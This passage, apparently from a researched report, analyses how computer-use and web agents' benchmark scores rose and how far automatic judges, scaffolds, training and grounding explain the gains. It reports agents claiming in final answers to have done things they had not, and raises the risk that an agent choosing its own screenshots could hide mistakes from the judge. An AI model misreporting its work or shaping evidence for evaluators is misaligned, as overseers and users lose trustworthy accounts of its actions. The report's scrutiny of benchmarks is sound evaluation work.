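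The most recent results suggest that agents no longer need site-specific hints for a top score. Wizwand lists cotomi Act at 74.4% in its basic form and 75.7% with extra computation at test time. The only hints cotomi Act received concern the format of the answers. Both scores exceed those of OpAgent, CUGA and Operator, which all had hints about the sites. Format hints still prepare an agent for the test, because they help it satisfy the evaluator, but they do not tell it where to find anything.

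Better models probably account for much of this. On another of Wizwand's lists, *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)*, GPT-4o scores 31.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36% in BrowserGym, a general-purpose testing framework. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 53.8% in April 2026 with different software around it. GPT-4o's score in BrowserGym is within two points of the score for SteP, which uses a hand-written library. The list may not cover all 812 tasks, so the comparison is rough.

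According to Steel.dev, OpAgent's 71.6% comes from a system in which Gemini 3 Pro plans, reviews and summarises the work, while a separately trained 72-billion-parameter model finds the elements on the screen. The system also had site hints, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much each part contributed.

A better test of general skill is to run an agent on many sites its developers did not prepare for. WebArena has copies of only a few sites. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 20 self-hosted applications, and the best agents complete 62.3% of its tasks. The other way to test agents on more sites is to use the live web.

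### WebVoyager: from 59.1% to 97.1%

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent and a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub and Google Flights. The researchers took a few tasks from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web, and had GPT-4 Turbo write more in the same style. They then checked that the answers were available on the sites. No task requires logging in.

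Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable list of correct answers, because prices and flight times change and many of the questions are open-ended. For the main results, people judged whether each attempt had succeeded from its screenshots and actions. The WebVoyager agent, using GPT-4 Turbo with vision and at most 15 steps, completed 59.1% of the tasks. A version that read only page text scored 40.1%. GPT-4 with OpenAI's own browsing tools scored 30.8% overall and 2.4% on Google Flights.

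Hongliang He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as an automatic judge. It put their agent's success rate at 57.1%, close to the human verdict. On a sample of 300 tasks, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time, about as consistent as the people were with one another. Most later developers adopted automatic judging because it is much cheaper than human judging.

Scores depend on the judge, however. Replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o as the judge raised one agent's score from 57.1% to 63.0%, and raised the score of an agent running on GPT-4o from 55.5% to 64.1%, though neither agent did anything differently. He et al. noticed that all three models they tried as judges tended to favour their own results.

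Scores climbed quickly over the next two years. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) cites 52.6% for WILBUR and 73.1% for Agent-E, both text-based agents. Xue, Qi and colleagues noted in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that by early 2025 OpenAI and the developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, were claiming close to 90%. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator. The Browser Use score came from WebVoyager's automatic evaluator.

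Magnitude, another browser agent, later reached 93.9%. Its developers also drew up a reduced list of 590 tasks, leaving out those that changes to the websites had made obsolete. Andreux and colleagues tested Surfer 2 on this list and reported 97.1%, or about 17 failures.

Surfer 2 used four models on WebVoyager. OpenAI's o3 broke the task into parts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose each action, and H Company's Holo1.5 located the element to click. GPT-4.1 checked each proposed answer against recent screenshots and had the agent continue if it found a problem. Andreux and colleagues moved the Google Search tasks to Bing and routed traffic through changing IP addresses to avoid being blocked, but anti-bot checks still stopped the agent on some Cambridge Dictionary tasks.

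GPT-4o judged the result, with no human review. It was called three times, each time with the last five screenshots, and the majority verdict counted. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes that all three votes share, such as accepting a confident but false answer. Surfer 2's own checker, GPT-4.1, works much like the judge. Both are OpenAI models that read the answer and the screenshots, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts may be more likely to pass the judge as well.

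Andreux and colleagues estimate that language models misjudge 5% to 10% of attempts in this kind of evaluation. Surfer 2's failure rate was 2.9%, below that range, so a further gain could easily reflect judging errors more than the agent's ability. The same applies to Surfer 2's score of 100%, which counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

### An Illusion of Progress?

Xue and colleagues, at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that web agents were anywhere near 90% reliable. They built a benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and had people judge every attempt.

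The researchers started with 650 crowdsourced tasks from the original Mind2Web, 47% of which were invalid or had outdated solutions because the websites had changed. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They left out tasks with ambiguous instructions and sites with strong bot protection.

The benchmark rates each task's difficulty by the number of steps a human annotator took. It has 83 easy tasks of up to 5 steps, 143 medium tasks of 6 to 10, and 74 hard tasks of 11 or more. Each attempt began on the relevant website, and the prompt included an instruction not to use Google Search. At least two people reviewed every attempt, and a third settled any disagreement.

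The table gives the success rates for all six agents, first as judged by people and then by WebJudge, an automatic evaluator that the researchers developed in the same study.

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
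| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Operator scored about 26 points lower here than on WebVoyager, Agent-E about 45 points lower and Browser Use almost 60. Browser Use had scored about the same as Operator on WebVoyager, but here it completed half as many tasks. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as three later agents.

Xue and colleagues traced much of the inflation to easy tasks. They wrote a deliberately simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without otherwise using the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. It solved 22% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, including about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones. A high WebVoyager score can therefore come largely from search, with little of the clicking, filtering and form-filling the benchmark was supposed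 to measure.

WebVoyager's automatic judge was also a problem. Running on GPT-4o, it agreed with people on only 73.9% of the new tasks, compared with the 85.3% agreement that He and colleagues had found for GPT-4V in 2024. This was mainly because it read the agents' final answers, in which agents often claimed to have done things they had not. It was also poor at judging long attempts because it was given every screenshot at once, and Operator sometimes produced more than 100.

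The WebVoyager evaluator disagreed with people on 28.7% of Browser Use's attempts. If every disagreement was a failure that the evaluator counted as a success, its leniency would have raised the agent's score from 30.0% to 58.7%. This rough upper limit is still well short of 90%, so easy tasks must explain a large part of the difference.

WebJudge lists the requirements in the instruction, rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones, then uses these and the record of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It does not use the agent's final answer. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, its verdicts matched human ones 85.7% of the time, and its success rates were off by 3.8 points on average. This version underestimated every agent's success rate, while the GPT-4o version overestimated them all, by as much as 10.5 points for Operator.

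The agents were much better at short, easy tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%. Across all six agents, the average success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Operator's most common mistake, which made up 57.7% of its errors, was to apply the wrong filter or sorting option or leave one out. It often missed a limit on price or date. It took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotators on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

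In the study, Operator and Claude 3.7 did about twice as well as the older agents under the same conditions, without instructions tailored to the 136 sites, so the study does not show that web agents had stopped improving. The WebVoyager scores had overstated the agents' ability and obscured large differences between them.

### Online-Mind2Web since the study

Later scores vary widely with the software around the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that re-runs agents on many benchmarks, SeeAct with GPT-5 had the best of 22 Online-Mind2Web results, at 42.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% with Browser Use, compared with 56.3% with Anthropic's own computer-use tools in Xue and colleagues' earlier test, which human judges graded. The project has since stopped adding new models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page.

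In 2026, Microsoft reported a far higher score of 86.67%, with GPT-5.4 completing 260 of the 300 tasks using Microsoft's software. An automatic evaluator judged the attempts using the benchmark's default settings. Microsoft calls this the highest score among open-source systems in the benchmark's automatically judged category.

Automatic judging probably does not explain most of the 25-point lead over Operator's 61.3%. In the original study, even the generous version of WebJudge overstated no agent's success rate by more than 10.5 points. However, Microsoft told the agent to save screenshots at critical points and log its actions for the judge. An agent that chooses its own screenshots might leave out one that shows a mistake, and the original study did not test the judge under those conditions. Human review of even a sample of the 260 successes would help establish how many are real.

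### How the scores compare with people

On WebArena, agents have almost caught up with the human baseline. Cotomi Act's 75.7% is 2.5 points below the students' 78.24%, but the students attempted only 170 tasks, so their figure has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Including the agent's uncertainty, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance. An agent would need to score about 85% to be clearly ahead of the students.

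Andreux and colleagues say that Surfer 2 exceeds human performance on WebArena when it has multiple attempts. Its 84.9% score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passed the benchmark's evaluator. A user would not have that evaluator and would have to find the right result among the ten. The students who set the human baseline had one attempt at each task, so the fair comparison is with Surfer 2's single-attempt score of 69.6%.

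Agents may succeed more often than the scripts' scores indicate. Xue and colleagues reprint data from a 2025 study in which people reviewed agents' attempts on samples of several benchmarks. On WebArena, the reviewers accepted 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts, while the scripts accepted only 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. If the scripts undercount newer agents' successes by even half as much, the best agents have already passed the students' score of 78%. But that score may be too low for the same reason.

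The gap is much larger on VisualWebArena. In the same data, reviewers accepted 35.9% of GPT-4o's attempts and the scripts accepted 17.4%, compared with 88.7% for people. These results are for models from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better, but the results do not show that agents have reached the human level on this benchmark.

The live-web benchmarks have no human success rate. Surfer 2's 97.1% on WebVoyager is higher than any human baseline on the other web suites, but people might also score in the high nineties on WebVoyager, where a crude search agent can solve about half the tasks. Human annotators worked through the Online-Mind2Web tasks to count the steps, so people can complete them, but their work does not show how often an ordinary user would succeed on the first try. Without that number, there is no way to tell whether 86.67% is better or worse than a person would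 do.

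## How much came from better models

Most new records came from a newer model running in new software, often with more steps, so the records alone do not show how much the model contributed. The verified OSWorld results allow closer comparisons because they include six Claude models with the same listed settings and several scaffolds that were each run with more than one model.

### Six Claude models under the same settings

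The entries below come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. Each model made one attempt per task of up to 100 steps, received only screenshots and could not run code.

| Model | Date of run | Success rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 Jul 2025 | 35.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 Jul 2025 | 41.4% | +5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 Oct 2025 | 62.9% | +21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 Mar 2026 | 72.1% | +9.2 |
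| Claude Opus 5 | 1 Aug 2026 | 83.4% | +11.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 Aug 2026 | 86.0% | +2.6 |

The success rate rose by 50.4 points from the first model to the last, from 35.6% to 86.0%. The two smallest gains are from the best-controlled comparisons, between models run on the same day. The other three gains, which total 42.0 points, are between runs months apart, so something other than the model may also have changed.

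The tasks may have changed, because XLANG Lab updates OSWorld continuously, which Epoch AI calls contrary to standard practice. The software connecting the model to the virtual machine may have changed too. For the July 2025 runs, XLANG Lab wrote its own Claude agent, drawing on an earlier project and on usage examples from the model providers. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) reports that newer Claude models can send several actions in one turn. A limit of 100 steps may therefore now allow well over 100 actions.

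The leaderboard also doesn't list how much each model reasoned before acting. *Qwen-CUA* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0% when it wrote about 3,600 tokens (word fragments) per task and 83.3% when it wrote about 21,800. The last two models belong to different product tiers from the four Sonnets, so the 11.3-point gain from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5 is not purely due to a newer generation.

These differences probably explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic's revised testing software added 5.8 points to Claude Mythos Preview's score, and the extra reasoning added 3.3 points to Opus 4.8's. If Fable 5 had benefited from both in full and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from neither, about 41 of the 50 points would remain. That estimate leaves out the task edits.

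The gain from a better model also depends on the step budget. Sonnet 4.5 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 27.3 points when both had 100 steps, but by only 15.8 points when both had 15. The newer model made better use of the extra steps, so the 11.5-point difference cannot be credited to the model or the budget alone.

### The same software with different models

The second comparison is Agent S3. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that, with a single attempt per task, it scored 49.8% with GPT-5 Mini, 61.1% with o3 and 62.6% with GPT-5. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0% on the verified leaderboard. The GPT-5 score comes from ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the Opus 4.5 score from five, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The 3.4-point difference between them is about five times its standard error. Changing the model while keeping the software the same raised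 the score by up to 16 points.

Four other frameworks on the board also have entries with two models. They had 100 steps, except for UiPath's agent, which had 50.

| Framework | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B | GPT-4o: 29.3% | o3: 51.0% | 21.7 |
| GTA1 | o3: 53.1% | GPT-5: 63.4% | 10.3 |
| UiPath Screen Agent | GPT-5: 53.6% | Opus 4.5: 64.4% | 10.8 |
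| Pointer Agent | Sonnet 4.6: 81.5% | Opus 4.7: 83.6% | 2.1 |

Jedi-7B is a small model that finds elements on the screen for a larger one. Its two entries have the same date, so the 21.7-point difference between them is good evidence for the effect of the larger model.

The same change of model can matter much more in one framework than in another. GTA1 scored 10.3 points higher with GPT-5 than with o3, while Agent S3 gained only 1.5 points from the same change. UiPath's agent scored 10.8 points higher with Opus 4.5 than with GPT-5, while Agent S3 gained 3.4. GTA1's two entries were submitted two to three months apart, as were UiPath's, so their developers may have improved the software as well. Agent S3 may also make up for some of the weaker models' mistakes.

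Some of the models' improvement did not come from training for computer use. XLANG Lab notes that o3 scored 23.0% on its own, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o, and suggests that better general training and reasoning could help even when developers aren't targeting computer use. However, developers of the leading agents do train for it, and several have published their methods.

### How developers train a model to use a computer

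Training usually starts with imitation. A person carries out a task while a program records every screenshot, click and keystroke. The developer then trains the model to predict the person's next action from the instruction and screenshots. In July 2025, XLANG Lab concluded that large collections of such recordings were the main reason for the leading models' success.

Recordings show what people did but not why, so the Qwen team had another model write the reasoning for each step from the screenshots and the person's action, then discarded explanations that did not fit. The team's annotators worked on desktops containing personal files and histories, and in specialist software such as the 3D program Blender. Their recordings include mistakes and recoveries, which a model needs to see to learn how to recover from errors.

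OpenCUA, from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI, is a prominent open example of imitation training. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 34.8%, while Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model of the same size, scored 3.9%. ByteDance's early UI-TARS, with 72 billion parameters, scored 27.1%. This compares finished models, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Recordings are expensive, so developers also generate tasks automatically. Each needs a starting state and an evaluator, as OSWorld tasks do. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used several language-model agents for this. One agent reads documentation, works in a live virtual desktop, and proposes a task with a script to check it. Another reviews whether the instruction is clear and the script makes sense. A third tries the task to see whether it is possible and whether the script checks the result correctly.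 Failed proposals go back for repair.

This process produced more than 24,000 tasks, and nearly 3,000 of them passed every filter. Some were built from the model's own attempts. When the model failed a task, the system looked for the step where it first went wrong and split the task into easier ones. When the model succeeded at several similar tasks, the system combined them into a harder one. In an expert audit, the scripts' verdicts matched human judgments on 82.5% of the attempts, so about one in six verdicts was probably wrong.

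Generated tasks make reinforcement learning possible on a large scale. The model attempts a task many times, the evaluator scores the final state of each rollout, and training makes the choices in the better rollouts more likely. The Qwen team used groups of 16 rollouts per task. If $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, including a pointless click in a successful attempt. The model can only learn which actions matter from the pattern across many rollouts.

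If all 16 rollouts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for tasks of intermediate difficulty. The Qwen team ran eight trial attempts at each task and kept those with between one and seven successes. Lv and colleagues instead updated an estimate of the model's success rate $p$ on each task throughout training and chose most tasks with a weight of

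$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

Frontier Sampling gives a weight of 1 to a task the model completes half the time, and 0.28 to one it completes 10% or 90% of the time.

Long attempts pose another problem because dozens of screenshots soon fill the model's memory. Both teams kept recent screenshots and replaced older ones with text. Lv and colleagues tested different limits on the number of screenshots kept, using a task that involved saving several open web pages as PDFs, each named after its article. With five screenshots, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts. With one, it lost track of the naming rule and failed all eight. With eight or more, it repeated actions in a loop and again failed all eight.

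The Qwen team's final run made 1,000 updates, each with up to 2,048 rollouts, or about two million attempts in all, which is more than human annotators could record. The run took roughly five days on 512 processors.

### What each stage of training added

Lv and colleagues ran an ablation on an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, removing one part of the system and measuring how far the score fell. All the scores below are for OSWorld.

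| Version | Success rate | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 68.7% | |
| Without tasks derived from the model's attempts | 64.6% | 4.1 |
| Without Frontier Sampling | 63.7% | 5.0 |
| Without the limit on recent screenshots | 62.2% | 6.5 |
| Without any generated tasks | 43.9% | 24.8 |

The last row is the original model's score, since without generated tasks there was nothing to train on. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same model's score as 41.8%, taken from its developer's report. Removing any one refinement still left at least 18 of the 24.8 points gained. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on thousands of tasks with automatic checks, although the ablation can't show how much was due to the tasks and how much to reinforcement learning.

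At least for small models, this sort of training can outweigh a sizeable difference in initial ability. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which began at 33.9% and ended at 67.7%, within about a point of the Qwen3.5 agent. A third model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, ended at 66.5%.

Reinforcement learning added much less to Qwen-CUA, a far larger model that had already learned from human recordings and other models' demonstrations. During the final training run, its score on a held-out set of tasks rose from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%. It scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3.7, Alibaba's earlier general model, so much of that 12.9-point gain may have come before the final run. But earlier rounds of training helped choose and improve the demonstrations, so the 3.6-point rise in the final run probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed overall. The Qwen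 team warns that the gains between rounds are not controlled comparisons, because it changed the data and tasks each time.

UI-TARS-2 and EvoCUA were also trained on whole attempts with automatic feedback. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 with reinforcement learning over many turns, and its verified score is 53.1%, about twice that of the early UI-TARS. EvoCUA, from the Chinese company Meituan, learned from its own attempts at generated tasks. Its score with 50 steps rose from 50.3% for the December 2025 version to 56.7% for the January 2026 version. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a single stage of training.

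### Small specialized models and large general ones

Larger models generally do better when the training is similar. OpenCUA scored 26.6% with 7 billion parameters, 34.8% with 32 billion and 45.0% with 72 billion. EvoCUA scored 46.1% with 8 billion and 56.7% with 32 billion. The advantage shrinks near the top of the scale. When the Qwen team applied the Qwen-CUA recipe to a model with over a trillion parameters, more than twice the original's 397 billion, the score rose only 1.4 points, to 87.6%.

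Specialized training can more than make up for a model's small size. Holo3-35B-A3B scored 80.4%, about level with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and ahead of several general models, including MiniMax M3 (75.2%) and Kimi K2.6 (73.1%). Among the single models on the verified board that work without code, only the much newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 beat it by more than a point. Holo3's developer started from the Qwen3.5 architecture and trained on open datasets, synthetic trajectories and human-annotated examples, according to H Company's *Holo3 35B A3B*.

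The specialized 9-billion-parameter agent from Lv and colleagues scored 68.7% overall, compared with 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was better at operating individual programs, leading by 89.5% to 63.2% on VS Code and GIMP tasks, but no better at tasks that span several applications, where it scored 48.1% to Claude's 49.5%.

Specialized models can also lose much of their advantage in unfamiliar settings. Holo3 beat people on OSWorld but scored 67% on AndroidWorld, where people score 80.0%. H Company's *Holo3.1* announcement says that strong results in one setting do not necessarily carry over to another, and lists phones and different agent software among the causes. Holo3.1 reached 79.3% on AndroidWorld. The company's *Introducing Holo4* describes Holo3 as good with known interfaces and presents learning new ones as the next step.

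### Whether developers trained for the test

If developers train on tasks like those in OSWorld, or on OSWorld itself, the scores could overstate how much the models have improved at using computers in general. Cheating would be easy because XLANG Lab hosts the starting files and the correct final files on a public website and publishes records of the verified runs. Epoch AI rates the risk that this material has entered training data as "Medium".

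A model that has seen the reference files could benefit without memorizing whole solutions. Many instructions are ambiguous, and the model may learn which interpretation the evaluator accepts. It could also learn which tasks are impossible. Qwen-CUA lost credit on 4 of the 32 impossible tasks in its test, so its results show no sign of perfect recall on those tasks, but that is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

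Some researchers openly train on OSWorld tasks. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains on 222 of the 361 tasks and reserves the other 139, which involve Chrome or several applications, to test whether the training helps on unseen tasks. It also tests the agent on Windows Agent Arena without any Windows training. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* keeps its evaluation tasks separate from the tasks it uses to generate training data. These are sound experiments, but a score on the 222 training tasks would not be comparable with an ordinary OSWorld score.

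The effect of training on similar tasks is harder to judge. Lv and colleagues generated tasks for all ten OSWorld application categories and all six areas of ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. Their agent's score of 54.0% on ScienceBoard therefore does not show transfer to unfamiliar programs. Qwen-CUA's developers include XLANG Lab, which knows OSWorld's tasks and evaluators very well. *Qwen-CUA* does not report training on OSWorld's tasks, but XLANG Lab's involvement makes results on other benchmarks especially important.

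The table compares Qwen-CUA with the earlier Qwen3.7 on six benchmarks. The fourth column gives the share of Qwen3.7's shortfall from 100% that Qwen-CUA closed. All the scores are self-reported, and some benchmarks give partial credit.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | Shortfall closed | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% | 86.2% | 48% | 83.4% |
| ScienceBoard | 35.5% | 64.5% | 45% | 66.8% |
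| WebArena | 46.2% | 64.2% | 33% | 65.6% |
| MacAgentBench (macOS) | 57.1% | 69.2% | 28% | 58.4% |
| Gym-Anything (200+ applications) | 33.1% | 46.3% | 20% | 47.3% |
| MyPCBench (one person's files and accounts) | 51.6% | 58.7% | 15% | 62.0% |

The model's scores on the other benchmarks also rose, by 7 to 29 points, which indicates that training taught it more than OSWorld. The size of those gains is uncertain because the Qwen team turned off Qwen3.7's reasoning mode in any tests it ran itself.

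Qwen-CUA still shows signs of some specialization. It closed the largest share of the shortfall on OSWorld, where it beats Opus 4.8 by 2.8 points, but it trails Opus 4.8 by 1 to 3 points on four of the other five benchmarks. By that comparison, OSWorld may overstate Qwen-CUA's ability by about 5 points. Its 10.8-point lead on macOS, however, suggests otherwise.

Claude's improvement also extends beyond OSWorld. Lv and colleagues list a ScienceBoard score of 15.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 36.9 points, even though the older model had the accessibility tree and the newer one had only screenshots. The same two models are 37.1 points apart on OSWorld, using Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have trained for both benchmarks, but that alone is unlikely to have produced such similar gains.

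New tasks provide a better check, since a model can't have trained on tasks that did not exist yet. *OS-Omni* (2026) introduces 300 long tasks across desktops, phones and the web. All three leading models in the study outperformed people on Linux, which makes it hard to attribute their OSWorld scores mainly to memorized files. The best result was 25.6 points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iOS. The models may have had far more practice on Linux, where OSWorld and much of the published training take place, or the Apple tasks may be harder for agents relative to people. A model that beats people on OSWorld can still be well behind them on another operating system.

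## How much came from locating the right screen element

A model can work out that it has to press Save and still click the wrong place. Grounding is the step that turns "the Save button" into screen coordinates such as (184, 108). Newer models are better partly because they ground better. To measure how much grounding contributes, researchers have to keep the planning model the same and change how the agent finds things on the screen.

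Even a small error rate matters, because most tasks take several clicks. If each click lands correctly with probability $a$, the chance that all $n$ clicks land is $a^n$. The median OSWorld task takes six actions. If all six were clicks, an agent with 90% accuracy would finish without a miss 53% of the time, and an agent with 98% accuracy would do so 89% of the time. Agents can often undo a misclick and try again, so real success rates should fall less steeply.

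### Misplaced clicks in the first OSWorld tests

Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts by agents running on GPT-4V and found inaccurate clicks, the most common error, in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote out the right steps in detail in their code comments but still clicked in the wrong place. One miss tended to cause others. Some agents used up their steps clicking repeatedly around the target, while others opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and couldn't get back. In a shopping task, one agent hit the favourites button instead of a product category and never recovered.

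An attempt can include a misclick and fail for another reason, so perfect clicking would not necessarily have prevented 75% of the failures. It can also be hard to tell a grounding error from a lack of knowledge. Asked to reduce a photo's brightness in GIMP, the agent named the right item in its code comments, Brightness-Contrast in the Colors menu. It guessed that the menu items were about 28 pixels apart, clicked, and opened Shadows-Highlights instead. Further guesses opened Exposure, Color Balance and Color Temperature. Xie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the agent did not know which menu to use.

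### Text listings and numbered marks

Agents can avoid much of this guessing by reading positions from the accessibility tree, the text listing of what is on the screen. The tree gives each element's corner and size, so an agent finds the centre by adding half the width and half the height. Another method, Set-of-Mark, draws a numbered box around each element. The model replies with a number, which the software converts to coordinates.

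The table shows OSWorld success rates for several models that Xie and colleagues tested with each kind of input. In the GPT-4V row, the result for the accessibility tree alone comes from the text-only version of GPT-4.

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
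| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot more than doubled the scores of both OpenAI models. GPT-4V gained mostly on tasks in a single program. Its score rose from 7.6% to 24.5% on the browser, mail and media tasks and from 4.1% to 18.4% on VS Code and GIMP. On tasks that span several applications, its score fell slightly, from 6.0% to 4.6%. Even with element positions supplied, GPT-4V was 60 percentage points below the students, so it had serious problems besides finding elements.

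The tree is an imperfect substitute for good grounding, however, because it can run to tens of thousands of tokens and is useful only if a program's developers have labelled its elements properly. Xie and colleagues expected agents to rely on screenshots alone in the long run, and the verified results support this. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard lists AutoGLM-OS, a 9-billion-parameter model, at 47.3% with the tree in August 2025. A version from the following month scored 48.0% without it.

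Marking screen elements with numbered boxes helped Gemini and Claude but not GPT-4o. A spreadsheet has so many cells that the boxes clutter the image, and some actions, such as placing a cursor between two letters, have no box to choose. Marks can also lead an agent to choose a worse method. To turn off a code check in VS Code, an agent without marks edited the settings file directly, while an agent with them looked for the right checkbox and failed.

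Marks also did not make agents robust to small changes on the screen. The best marked-screenshot agent succeeded 50.8% of the time on 28 tasks that it handled well. Moving the window, shrinking it or cluttering the screen with other programs reduced that to between 15.0% and 36.5%.

### Models trained to return coordinates

Later agents learned to find elements in the screenshot itself. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) divides agents into two-stage agents, which use a separate model for locating elements (grounding), and native agents, which use one model for both planning and grounding. Anthropic's and OpenAI's computer-use models are native agents.

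*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Jedi, a grounding model for two-stage agents. Tianbao Xie led both this work and the original OSWorld study. The team built versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by training Qwen2.5-VL on about four million new examples.

To teach the model icons, the team collected them from code repositories, websites and the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software. For components such as sliders and menus, the team had a language model adapt sample code from web development libraries, for example into a temperature control for an air conditioner. Rendering the code produced a screenshot and the exact position of every element, so nobody had to mark positions by hand. Whole-screen layouts came from design templates and from screenshots of agents at work. The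 model had to locate elements from instructions in some examples and describe elements from their locations in others.

Jedi's training data included about 2,000 screenshots from agents' attempts at OSWorld. These were a small part of the data, but they came from the benchmark that Jedi's developers later used to test it.

The team also built OSWorld-G, a test of 564 instructions, each paired with one screenshot. A click counts as correct if it lands inside a box drawn by an annotator. Jedi-7B scored 54.1%, compared with 31.4% for the model it started from. It was best at matching text (65.9%) and much worse at fine work such as placing a cursor or moving a slider (46.9%). If Jedi were right 54.1% of the time on ordinary clicks, it would get six in a row right 2.5% of the time. OSWorld-G must therefore be harder than typical clicking, or agents must recover from many of their misses.

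Part of the difficulty in OSWorld-G is working out which screen element an instruction refers to. Most models did better when Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote the instructions to describe the element itself. For example, they replaced "Open the filter function for search settings" with a description of a button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. A planner that describes elements precisely can therefore make the same grounding model more accurate.

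GTA1 changed how the grounding model learns. Developers had usually trained such models to predict the exact centre of an element, which penalizes clicks that would have worked. Savarese and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning. For each screenshot and description, the model makes several guesses $(x, y)$, and each guess earns a reward of

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \text{ and } y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

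where the limits are the edges of the element. Suppose a button runs from 100 to 160 across and from 40 to 60 down. A click at (105, 57) is 26 pixels from the centre but gets the full reward. Training then favours the guesses that scored above the group's average, using Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced.

This reward depends on accurate boxes, but animations and slow loading often misalign the recorded box with the screenshot. Savarese and colleagues ran a separate element detector on each screenshot and discarded the example unless a detected box had an overlap score of at least 0.3 with the recorded one. The score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes that overlap by half score 0.33, so the filter removes only clearly misplaced boxes.

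The team also had the model output coordinates immediately, because reasoning beforehand made it less accurate on single screenshots. But reasoning helped during live tasks, when the model was also given the goal and the earlier actions.

Native models improved over the same period. ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well models locate elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.7%, and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 scored 61.6%.

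### o3 with and without Jedi

The clearest evidence of what grounding adds comes from XLANG Lab's July 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 on OSWorld-Verified. The lab ran o3 both alone and as the planner for Jedi-7B, a grounding model. Neither agent could use the accessibility tree or coding actions.

| Step budget | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% | 33.3 |
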